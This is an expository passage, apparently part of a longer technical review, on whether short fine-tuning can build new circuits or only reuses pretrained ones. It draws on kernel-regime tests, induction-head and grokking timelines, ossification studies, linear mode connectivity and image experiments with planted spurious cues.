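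The toy model is also simpler than a transformer in other ways. Its connections don't interact, its two weights start equal, and it has no nonlinear steps, whereas a circuit in a transformer involves many weights that other circuits also use. The formula is good evidence that the share of training steps is a poor measure of what fine-tuning can build, but it can't predict how many steps a particular circuit needs. Observed formation times are a better guide to that.

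### Which parts of the computation the data reach

Concentrated data also leave most of what the model learned in pretraining untested. Shachaf and colleagues worked out the consequences for linear networks, assuming that pretraining has learned its task perfectly and that fine-tuning continues until it fits every example. For a model with a single layer and fewer fine-tuning examples than weights, the final weights are

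$$\gamma = P_\perp \theta_S + P_\parallel \theta_T$$

Here $\theta_S$ are the pretrained weights and $\theta_T$ are weights that would solve the new task. $P_\parallel$ keeps the part of a weight vector that lies in directions the fine-tuning inputs cover, and $P_\perp$ keeps the rest. Fine-tuning replaces the old solution in the directions those inputs cover and leaves it unchanged in the others. The length of pretraining does not appear in the result.

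In a network with more layers, fine-tuning can also change the response to inputs that the new data doesn't involve. For example, suppose a model with two inputs has pretrained weights (1, 1), and a new task calls for (2, 2). The only fine-tuning example has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 2. A one-layer model ends at (2, 1) because the example never involves the second input. In a deeper network, the two inputs share later layers, so strengthening the response to one also strengthens the response to the other. Shachaf and colleagues' formula gives about (2, 1.3) for two layers and approaches (2, 2) as the number of layers grows. The change to the second weight is useful here because the new task is a scaled-up version of the old one, but it would be an error if the new task changed only the first weight.

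The distance between the old and new weights only partly predicts how well fine-tuning will work. Shachaf and colleagues tested this on pairs of tasks from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one pair, the model learned to tell 2 from 3 and then 5 from 6. With 15 fine-tuning examples, the squared distance between the two tasks' weights correlated with accuracy at an R² of 0.68. A bound that also accounted for the direction of the difference relative to the main directions of the data reached 0.89.

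The effect of fine-tuning also depends on which weights developers train. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) examines linear attention models, a simplified form of the transformer. In experiments on linear regression, fine-tuning all the parameters produced low error on the new task but higher error when the model had to infer the opposite task from examples in the prompt. Training only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes along, preserved more of the ability to learn from the prompt. Including prompts with examples in the fine-tuning loss did not prevent the damage. These models are far simpler than a chatbot, but the results show that fine-tuning for one task can impair an existing, more general ability.

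### Learning without changing features

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior while leaving its features fixed. Suppose the weights move so little from their pretrained values $\theta_0$ that a linear approximation describes the model's output $f$ on an input $x$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. In this approximation, the list acts as the model's description of the input, and training only decides how much each entry should count. The description itself depends on the input and the pretrained weights, so it stays the same throughout fine-tuning. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. The kernel is a measure of similarity between inputs:

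$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

Under plain gradient descent, a training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$ in proportion to the kernel $K(x,x')$. Pretraining has already determined which inputs the model treats as similar, and fine-tuning in the kernel regime can't change that. In feature learning, however, the output's sensitivities to the parameters change during training.

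The connection $u = ab$ shows what the approximation leaves out. If the weights change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, the new strength is

$$a_0b_0 + b_0\,\Delta a + a_0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b$$

and the linear approximation drops the last term. When both weights start at 1 and grow by 0.1, the true strength is 1.21 and the approximation gives 1.20. When both start at 0.001 and grow to 1, the true strength is 1 but the approximation gives 0.002. A linear approximation can describe the adjustment of a strong connection, but it misses almost all of the growth of a new one.

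If fine-tuning always stayed in the kernel regime, where a model's features stay nearly fixed, the claim about reusing circuits would hold however long fine-tuning lasted. Even a large change in behavior would not refute the claim, since a model can combine the same features in new ways. Experiments are needed to determine whether real fine-tuning stays in this regime.

### Tests on language models

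Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran an early and fairly thorough test in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in masked words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They wrote each task as a blank to fill in. For a movie review, for example, the model might choose between "great" and "terrible" after "It was".

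A task counted as showing kernel behavior if it met three requirements. A classifier using only the fixed kernel had to reach at least 90 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance. The linear approximation of the fine-tuned model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The kernel itself had to change by less than 2.0 on average, relative to its original values. Eight of the 14 tasks met these requirements consistently across five randomly drawn training sets.

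Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers. The thresholds are generous. Half of the improvement can come from effects that the approximation omits, and an entry of the kernel can almost triple, since its relative change only has to stay below 2.0. In this test, "fixed features" therefore means features that changed at most moderately.

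The gap between the kernel classifier and fine-tuning varied a lot between tasks. On SST-2, a test of sentiment in movie reviews, the kernel classifier reached 89.2 percent accuracy and fine-tuning reached 89.7, with 64 examples per class. On TREC, which sorts questions by type, the kernel classifier reached 56.0 percent and fine-tuning reached 80.3, with 16 examples per class. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompt explains the difference, because the TREC prompt was a single colon, which gave the model little indication of what to fill in.

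Their theory supports this explanation. If the prompt turns a task into a special case of pretraining, a wide enough model already nearly solves it, so the errors that drive fine-tuning are small and the weights need to change little. Adding a new output layer removes this advantage. On tasks where the kernel classifier was within 3 points of fine-tuning with a prompt, the gap grew to as much as 16 points without the prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) notes that existing results do not directly cover a pretrained model with a randomly initialized output layer, and proves its own bounds only for sufficiently wide networks.

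Kernel behavior also depends on the settings developers choose, such as the learning rate. In one exception, on a set of news articles sorted by topic called AG News, the kernel classifier did nearly as well as fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam left the kernel regime. Malladi and colleagues had used the learning rate that performed best in their search, which was large enough to take the model out of the regime. They think fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could have solved the task without leaving it.

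In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ to the loss to keep fine-tuning in the linearized regime. The penalty pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values. Their upper bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off at a value proportional to $1/\lambda$ with it. Their proofs cover plain gradient descent with a squared-error loss, while their experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base with a variant of Adam and the usual classification loss.

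The table gives their results for two tasks. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The gap is the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear counterpart.

| Task | Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7 |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6 |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6 |
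| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6 |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2 |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3 |

A moderate penalty brought the model closer to its linear approximation with almost no loss of accuracy, so these tasks do not require much departure from it. But small weight changes are less closely tied to linear behavior than the theory might suggest. On SST-2, a penalty of 10 cut the distance the weights moved by a factor of more than seven, but it narrowed the gap between the model and its linear approximation by only about 18 percent. A penalty of 0.1 reduced the distance but widened the gap. The small weight changes measured after fine-tuning therefore don't establish that a model stayed in the kernel regime. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also say that fine-tuning does not always behave linearly without the penalty.

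Both tests used a model with 125 million parameters and classification tasks that are easy by current standards. The results make it plausible that some fine-tuning leaves features nearly fixed, especially when a good prompt lets the model use what it learned in pretraining. Neither test covered reinforcement learning or training a model to write long answers.

### Four fine-tuning regimes

Fine-tuning can have outcomes other than fixed features or entirely new ones. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied a network in which each input feature has its own two-weight connections, much like $ab$ above. They pretrained the network, kept the first-layer weights, reset the second-layer weights to a chosen size, and calculated what the network would learn from a new task.

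They classified the outcomes by whether fine-tuning favors features that were active in pretraining and whether it concentrates its changes on a few features or spreads them over many. They call concentrated learning "rich", because it results from feature learning, and spread-out learning "lazy".

| Regime | What fine-tuning does | Where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | Reuses old features with minimal adaptation | The new task uses all the old features |
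| Rich, pretraining-dependent | Reuses old features and refines them | The new task uses a subset of the old features |
| Rich, pretraining-independent | Learns a few features, whether old or new | The new task uses only new features |
| Lazy, pretraining-independent | Spreads its changes without regard to pretraining | None of the three tasks compared |

Reuse and feature learning trade off against each other. Many settings of the network would fit the fine-tuning examples, and each regime amounts to a different rule for choosing among them. At the lazy, pretraining-dependent extreme, training chooses the solution with the smallest value of

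$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|\beta_{\mathrm{PT},i}|}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the new strength of feature $i$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{PT},i}$ its strength after pretraining. Giving a feature a new strength of 1 costs 1 if its pretrained strength was 1, but 100 if that strength was 0.01. Fine-tuning therefore works through the old features whenever they can fit the data. At the rich, pretraining-independent extreme, the cost is $\sum_i |\beta_i|$. New features then cost no more than old ones, and the network has no reason to prefer what it learned in pretraining. Anguita and colleagues prove that no choice of starting weights gives both maximal reuse and maximal feature learning, though the rich, pretraining-dependent regime has some of each.

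The size of the random weights before pretraining largely determines whether fine-tuning changes the pretrained features or reuses them. If the first layer starts small relative to the second, its weights are still comparatively small after pretraining. When Anguita and colleagues then reset the second layer to near zero, the connections have to grow to fit the new task, and the features change as they grow. If the first layer starts large, its pretrained features are already strong enough to use with little change. The share of training time spent on fine-tuning does not affect this result, which supports the critic. But the researchers assume that pretraining and fine-tuning both run until the network fits its data perfectly, so their theory does not cover a fine-tuning run that stops early.

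The experiments testing these predictions used a ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. It was pretrained on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuned on the other two, with fifty random splits. Networks whose earlier layers started smaller than usual generalized better after fine-tuning. Making all the initial weights larger hurt performance, and shrinking the final layer after pretraining helped when the number of examples was intermediate. The individual settings did not always rank in the predicted order, but those differences were not statistically significant.

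Anguita and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the final layer's activations varied along fewer dimensions, nearly all of which were already present in the pretrained network. This matches the rich, pretraining-dependent regime, in which fine-tuning selects and refines features from pretraining. The benefit of small early layers persisted when they fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, and was slightly weaker with Adam.

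A small transformer gave a similar result on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, as hours do on a clock. The researchers pretrained it for a million steps on problems with three moduli, then fine-tuned it on each of nine moduli for 32,000 steps, 3.2 percent of the pretraining length. Smaller initial embedding weights generally helped. Moduli that shared no prime factors with the original three were noticeably harder. We would expect this if the model had to learn more new structure for them, but the researchers measured errors on held-out problems and did not look for circuits.

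None of these experiments shows which of the four regimes a large language model falls in. The theory also sets the network's output to zero before fine-tuning, but a language model normally starts fine-tuning with its pretrained behavior intact, which should favor reuse.

The objection is therefore right that structures that form slowly in pretraining need not form slowly in fine-tuning, because concentrated data and a good starting point can each make learning much faster. But a good starting point speeds up learning by giving fine-tuning features to reuse, and where those features are enough, the theory doesn't imply that fine-tuning will build new ones.

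## How quickly computational structures form and how long they last

Some computational structures can form quickly even though pretraining is long. A model that trains on 10 trillion tokens may finish forming some circuits in the first few billion. Researchers can estimate when a circuit formed by examining checkpoints saved during training.

### When induction heads appear

The best-known measurement concerns induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this drop was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training.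 A drop of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed over the same period. In a set of smaller models, the change came between 1 and 3 billion tokens.

The training loss has a visible bump at this point, where it briefly falls faster before flattening again. This is the only place in training where the curve departs from its steady flattening. The loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities would change it too little to see.

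The timing is rough for the large models because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each, with the number of steps doubling from one to the next. About one snapshot therefore falls inside the window. They saved the smaller models every 50 steps, and the change was abrupt in those models too.

The window in which induction heads form is much longer than LIMA's fine-tuning run in tokens, but the gap is far smaller in steps. The window spans 2.5 billion tokens, while the LIMA model had processed at most 7.5 million by its tenth pass through the data, about 330 times fewer. Most of the large models processed about a million tokens per pretraining step, so the window lasted about 2,400 steps, only eight times LIMA's 310. A fine-tuning run of 3,000 steps would be longer than the window, though it would normally use a much lower learning rate. The number of steps required therefore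 doesn't rule out building something comparable to induction heads during fine-tuning.

Formation also speeds up when part of the circuit is already available. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing how attention heads compute their keys, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to. In the modified models, each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

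$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ keeps the blending weight between 0 and 1. The change performs the function of the first head in the induction circuit, which records the preceding token. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never did, and two-layer models developed it earlier. This agrees with the learning-time formula for linear networks, in which a partly built connection takes less time to finish.

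How long a given kind of circuit takes to form also depends on the data. In a minimal copying task, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

### Slow construction behind a sudden gain

A model's behavior can improve suddenly after the underlying computational structure has been forming for a long time. A clear example is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but answers new questions correctly only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, each a single gradient step on all the training pairs. Training accuracy quickly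 reached 100 percent, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000.

From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. To add $a$ and $b$, it combines their angles, $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, with trigonometric identities such as

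$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

The score for each candidate answer $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over five frequencies. All five cosines reach their maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer, so it gets the highest score. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it.

Once they knew the mechanism, the researchers could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the output, which tests how well the circuit works alone. They also measured the training loss with those frequencies removed, which tests how well the network does by memorization. Training went through three phases:

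| Phase | Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Memorizes the training pairs without using the five frequencies | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The addition circuit grows and gradually takes over from memorization | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorizing components shrink away | Drops suddenly |

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, appears to be the main cause of the last two phases. The addition circuit fits the data with smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favors it. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization.

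Test accuracy does not show the second phase because it depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose the memorizing components give a wrong answer a score of 5 for a new pair. The circuit can raise the correct answer's score from 0 to 4 without changing accuracy. If cleanup then lowers the wrong answer's score from 5 to 3, the network suddenly gets the pair right, although both scores changed gradually.

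This makes quick gains in fine-tuning hard to interpret. Fine-tuning may have built a circuit quickly, or it may have removed something that kept an older circuit from determining the answer. In this network, the circuit for addition had already been growing for 8,000 epochs by epoch 9,400. If someone had called the training after that point "fine-tuning", the ability to add would have seemed to appear in a short run.

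However, grokking does not show that circuits generally form slowly. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, training and test loss fell together and the delay disappeared. Barez and colleagues describe later work in which researchers induced or eliminated grokking by changing the size of the initial weights. They also describe an account of grokking as a competition between the memorizing circuit and the general one. This account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general rule loses it when training continues on a smaller dataset. The general circuit is therefore not necessarily permanent.

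Language models also show signs of early preparation. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked the head that became the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, an open model with published checkpoints. The number of independent directions in which the head's output varied rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens. At 1.07 billion tokens, the head's attention to the token it should copy was still less than 4 times what an even spread would give, but at the next checkpoint examined, 6.3 billion, it was 172 times. The head was changing well before it could do its final job, but it is unclear whether the early changes were part of building the induction circuit, because the same measure also rises in heads that take on other roles.

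### What appears later and what gets replaced

Other structures form much later than induction heads. Xu compared ten checkpoints of each of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. Xu counted induction heads and attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text, whatever that token is.

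Two studies of OLMo-2, a later model family, cover structures that help models use information in a prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested when models copy a label from earlier in the prompt. Both model sizes already copied repeated labels at the first checkpoint examined, but the smaller model learned only later not to copy when every label had appeared just once. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted retrieval heads, which find relevant information elsewhere in a text and copy it. The count stayed near 100 for half of a long training run and then rose about 3.5 times.

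| Structure | Model | Training tokens when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| At least three strong induction heads | Pythia 1B | 6 billion |
| | OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion or fewer |
| | OLMo 1B | 23 billion |
| Attention sinks in at least half of all heads | OLMo 1B | 264 billion |
| | Pythia 1B | 300 billion |
| | OLMoE 1B-7B | 419 billion |
| Holding back labels seen only once | OLMo-2 7B | 42 billion or fewer |
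| | OLMo-2 1B | 315 to 839 billion |
| Sharp rise in retrieval heads | OLMo-2 | about 2,014 billion |

These figures are approximate because the checkpoints are often far apart. The label test used only thirty prompts per checkpoint, and the retrieval-head result comes from a single training run. Even so, the times range from a few billion tokens to about 2 trillion, so no single rate describes how quickly structures form in pretraining, and none can be applied to fine-tuning.

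A late appearance also doesn't prove that a structure formed slowly. The number of retrieval heads stayed flat for a long time and then rose abruptly, and these heads may have formed quickly once another condition was met, such as a lower learning rate or an earlier circuit that they depend on. Some evidence suggests that structures form in a regular order. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studied models that developers deepened during training or that run the same layers repeatedly, and found that heads encoding the task shown in a prompt emerged later than induction heads. Most of the deepened model's strongest induction heads came from early ones that the developers had copied into new layers and trained further.

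Early structures do not always last, even when the ability they support does. Xu compared the induction heads present when the circuit first formed with those in the final model, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. This ratio was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had lost almost all their induction behavior by the end, while other heads had developed it. In OLMo, the early induction heads all remained and new ones formed.

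The final circuits contained only three or four heads, so one or two changes make a large difference to these numbers. Xu's ablations also suggest that counting every head that lost its induction pattern can overstate the turnover. Heads that became attention sinks stopped contributing to induction, but those that became detectors of repeated tokens remained important to it. The results still count against the strongest form of path dependence, in which early circuits survive to the end of training, because the model kept the induction mechanism but replaced some of its heads.

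*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a more complete replacement in a two-layer transformer trained on a small task. Early in training, first-layer heads helped produce the answer. After induction heads formed in the second layer, cutting the first layer's direct path to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 percent.

Features keep changing too, sometimes long after a test shows no further improvement. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how three models with about a billion parameters learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. Pythia 1B's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90 percent at 4 billion, then stayed roughly level until 286 billion. The researchers fitted one shared dictionary of features to several checkpoints and estimated how much deleting each feature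 would hurt the model's preference for the correct verb. They then calculated what share of a feature's total effect fell at each checkpoint:

$$\text{share}_{i,c} = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{i,c}|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{i,c'}|}$$

Here $\mathrm{IE}_{i,c}$ is the estimated effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so nearly all its effect came after accuracy had leveled off. Early in training, the model relied more on features that detect particular word fragments, such as "-ans", and later it relied more on features for grammatical categories. In BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model, features shared across languages gradually replaced features for separate languages.

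Bayazit and colleagues looked only at a middle layer, estimated effects from gradients, and labeled the features by hand. The choice of checkpoints can also change the result. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that 24.1 percent of the features in a Pythia 1B dictionary peaked early and then decayed. The share fell to 0.02 percent in a new dictionary fitted for the same model without the checkpoints before step 256. Counts of replaced features are therefore much less reliable than evidence that a particular head gained or lost a function.

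### Whether long pretraining hardens a model

Fine-tuning might still fail to build new structure if long pretraining makes a model less able to learn. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, called this "ossification". They pretrained transformers of many sizes on 24 billion characters of text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and compared them with models trained only on the code.

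With little code to learn from, pretraining helped enormously. A 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters did as well as a model trained from scratch on about a thousand times as much. In this range, the amount of extra code that pretraining was worth followed

$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^4 \, D_F^{0.18} \, N^{0.38}$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of fine-tuning code and $N$ the number of parameters. Using 100 times as much code raises $D_T$ by a factor of only 2.3, so the benefit of pretraining shrinks relative to the new data.

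The smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained if they had more than 100 million characters of code to train on. The pretrained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size needed to come close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues compare pretraining in this case to a bad starting point from which the model has trouble recovering. They had chosen their training settings for models trained from scratch and did not test whether better settings would remove the problem. They also thought that large models might behave differently.

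Ossification therefore appeared where fine-tuning data were plentiful, whereas the argument about short fine-tuning concerns cases where they are scarce. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) also suggests ossification in models of molecules, because the advantage of pretraining shrank as the fine-tuning dataset grew. But this is weak evidence, since the advantage would also shrink if the model learned from the new data what it would otherwise have learned from pretraining.

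In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. After fine-tuning on a dataset of human preferences about assistant answers, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on an instruction-following test than the one with 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2 percent worse on ARC, a set of science questions, and fell to about the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. When the researchers instead trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving performance on that task but caused more forgetting elsewhere.

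All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run, so they differed in learning rate as well as training length. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They added random noise to the weights and measured the loss on ordinary web text. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised the loss more in these models, and with enough pretraining the extra increase outweighed the benefit of starting from a better model.

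Their analysis of a two-layer linear network explains how this can happen. The network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If noise of variance $\gamma^2$ then disturbs its weights, learning one more feature of strength $\sigma_n$ changes the expected loss by about

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

where $d$ is the width of the network. Learning the feature lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to damage, which costs $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 still lowers the loss by 3, but one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Late in pretraining the remaining features are weak, so learning them can leave the network worse off once something disturbs its weights.

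A sensitive model loses more of its old abilities for a given change to its weights. Ossification is a different problem, in which a model cannot reach a low loss on the new task even with plenty of data. Hernandez and colleagues found signs of ossification in very small models. Springer and colleagues mainly found sensitivity, although performance on the new task also fell in some cases. In their small models, it fell on two of six tasks even with the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

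The two problems can look alike in practice. Developers can protect a sensitive model by lowering the learning rate or penalizing weight changes, but the model may then learn less of the new task. That would be a result of the protection, not evidence that the model could not learn. Small weight changes also do more damage in a model that has trained for longer, which is evidence against the idea that long pretraining makes a model's computation harder to disturb. Neither group examined circuits, so it remains unclear whether the circuits for the forgotten abilities were gone or were still there but no longer controlled the output.

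## The loss landscape around a pretrained model

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights a short distance, but this can still do a lot of damage if the loss rises steeply nearby. Researchers study the region around a model by checking whether the loss rises along the straight line between two trained models, or by measuring how far one model's weights can move in a chosen direction before its abilities fail.

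### The straight line between two models

Let $A$ and $B$ be the weights of two models with the same architecture. The models have linear mode connectivity if, for every $t$ from 0 to 1,

$$L((1-t)A + tB) \leq (1-t)\,L(A) + t\,L(B)$$

The weights on the left-hand side are $A$ at $t=0$, $B$ at $t=1$ and the average of the two at $t=0.5$. If the loss rises above the right-hand side for some $t$ between 0 and 1, there is a barrier between the models. Two good models without a barrier between them share a basin, a connected region of weights where the loss stays low.

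Networks trained from different random weights can have a loss barrier between them simply because their neurons are in different orders. A network and a copy with the neurons in each layer reordered give identical outputs, but averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons and produces a network that performs badly. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) therefore reorders one network's neurons to match the other's before drawing a line between their weights. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model rarely have this problem, because they start with the same neurons in the same order.

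A pretrained model and its fine-tuned versions often share a basin. Lubana and colleagues cite Neyshabur and colleagues (2020), who found no barrier between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version when they measured loss on the pretraining data. Another sign comes from "model souping", in which developers fine-tune one pretrained model several times with different settings and average the resulting weights. The averaged model often beats the individual models on image recognition, which would be unlikely if its weights lay on a barrier.

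### Whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more predictable

Fine-tuned models do not always share a basin. Robert Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, suggested that whether they do depends on how close pretraining came to convergence, the point where further training would barely lower the loss. He inferred that fine-tuning is path dependent if pretraining stops far from convergence, so runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different mechanisms and respond differently to unfamiliar inputs.

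Kirk's main evidence is a contrast between two early language models. Separate fine-tuning runs of BERT on the same task often had barriers between them, and the models generalized differently. Runs of RoBERTa, which was pretrained for much longer on more data, did not have these barriers. Averaging fine-tuned RoBERTa models worked even when the runs used different datasets for the same kind of task. A study of T5, another model with long pretraining, also found connected runs, and runs from later checkpoints of RoBERTa-base were more likely to be connected than runs from earlier ones. Kirk also cites OpenAI's work on summarization, where researchers trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and got better results by choosing the best one. This suggests the seed mattered, and he guesses that the underlying model was far from convergence.

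One proposed explanation is that a pretrained model has many features that could solve the new task, and several combinations fit the fine-tuning data equally well. After long pretraining, one set may stand out as the most predictive, so every fine-tuning run uses it. After short pretraining, chance has more influence on which set a run uses.

Kirk noted that he wrote the post in about two hours and that experiments could test its claims. He found the T5 study less convincing because it trained only one pair of models per experiment, and he warned that a very large learning rate can push any model into a different basin. The comparison of BERT with RoBERTa is weak evidence about pretraining length because two models can differ in other ways. Comparing checkpoints of one model is a better test, but that result comes from the T5 study, which Kirk trusted least.

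In 2023, Kirk expected the largest language models to behave like BERT when fine-tuned, because developers had trained them on each text only once and stopped well before convergence. He expected more consistent fine-tuning from models that were small for the amount of data they had seen, such as LLaMA. By that reasoning, fine-tuning should be even more consistent for OLMo-1B, which was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens.

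The BERT runs all started from the same pretrained weights but generalized differently, so pretraining alone cannot have determined how the final models generalized. Even if Kirk's explanation is wrong, the short fine-tuning at least determined which of the available features each model relied on.

### Images with planted cues

Lubana and colleagues tested directly whether fine-tuning changes what a model relies on. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and added to each a small box positioned according to the photograph's class. A network could then classify a photograph by recognizing the object or by locating the box. Networks tend to learn the easier rule, so they may rely on the box, a spurious cue that predicts the class in training but has nothing to do with the object.

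The researchers call two models mechanistically similar if both keep their accuracy under the same set of changes to the input. If moving the box lowers one model's accuracy but not the other's, the two use different mechanisms. This definition compares only which properties of the input the models use, so two models could count as similar even if their circuits carry out different procedures on those properties.

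In one experiment, researchers trained image networks for 100 epochs on pictures with a box as a cue, then fine-tuned them for another 100 epochs on pictures without the cue. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned networks stayed linearly connected to the originals and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated the two networks, and the fine-tuned one ignored the box. Fine-tuning lasted as many epochs as the original training, so a short fine-tuning run cannot explain why the smaller learning rates failed to remove the reliance on the box. But a large learning rate can also destroy useful features and leave a network that needs almost as much data as one trained from scratch.

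There was one exception at small learning rates. When every training picture had a cue that matched its class, the network learned nothing about the objects themselves, so it had no usable mechanism for pictures without cues. Fine-tuning on such pictures therefore produced a barrier and a different mechanism. This supports the claim that fine-tuning tends to reuse existing mechanisms, and shows that it can build a new one when reuse is impossible.

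A second experiment used much less fine-tuning data. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 pictures and fine-tuned it on 2,500 others without cues. The table gives accuracy in percent when 80 percent of the original training pictures had a cue. For the last column, they replaced the object but kept the box, so high accuracy means the network relies on the box. Chance is 10 percent.

| Training method | No box | Matching box | Box moved at random | Object replaced |
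|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| Training from scratch on the 2,500 pictures | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

The ordinary fine-tuned networks were about 70 percent accurate on pictures without a box, so a developer who tested them only on those pictures would see no sign of a problem. With a randomly placed box, accuracy fell to between 16 and 38 percent.

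The fine-tuning data partly explain this failure. They contained no boxes, so relying on the box never raised the loss, and training did little to remove that mechanism. Training on pictures with misleading boxes would have penalized the reliance directly, but none of the ordinary methods in the comparison did this. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can leave an unwanted mechanism in place when the data never trigger it, but not that fine-tuning cannot remove one.

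### Forcing a change of mechanism

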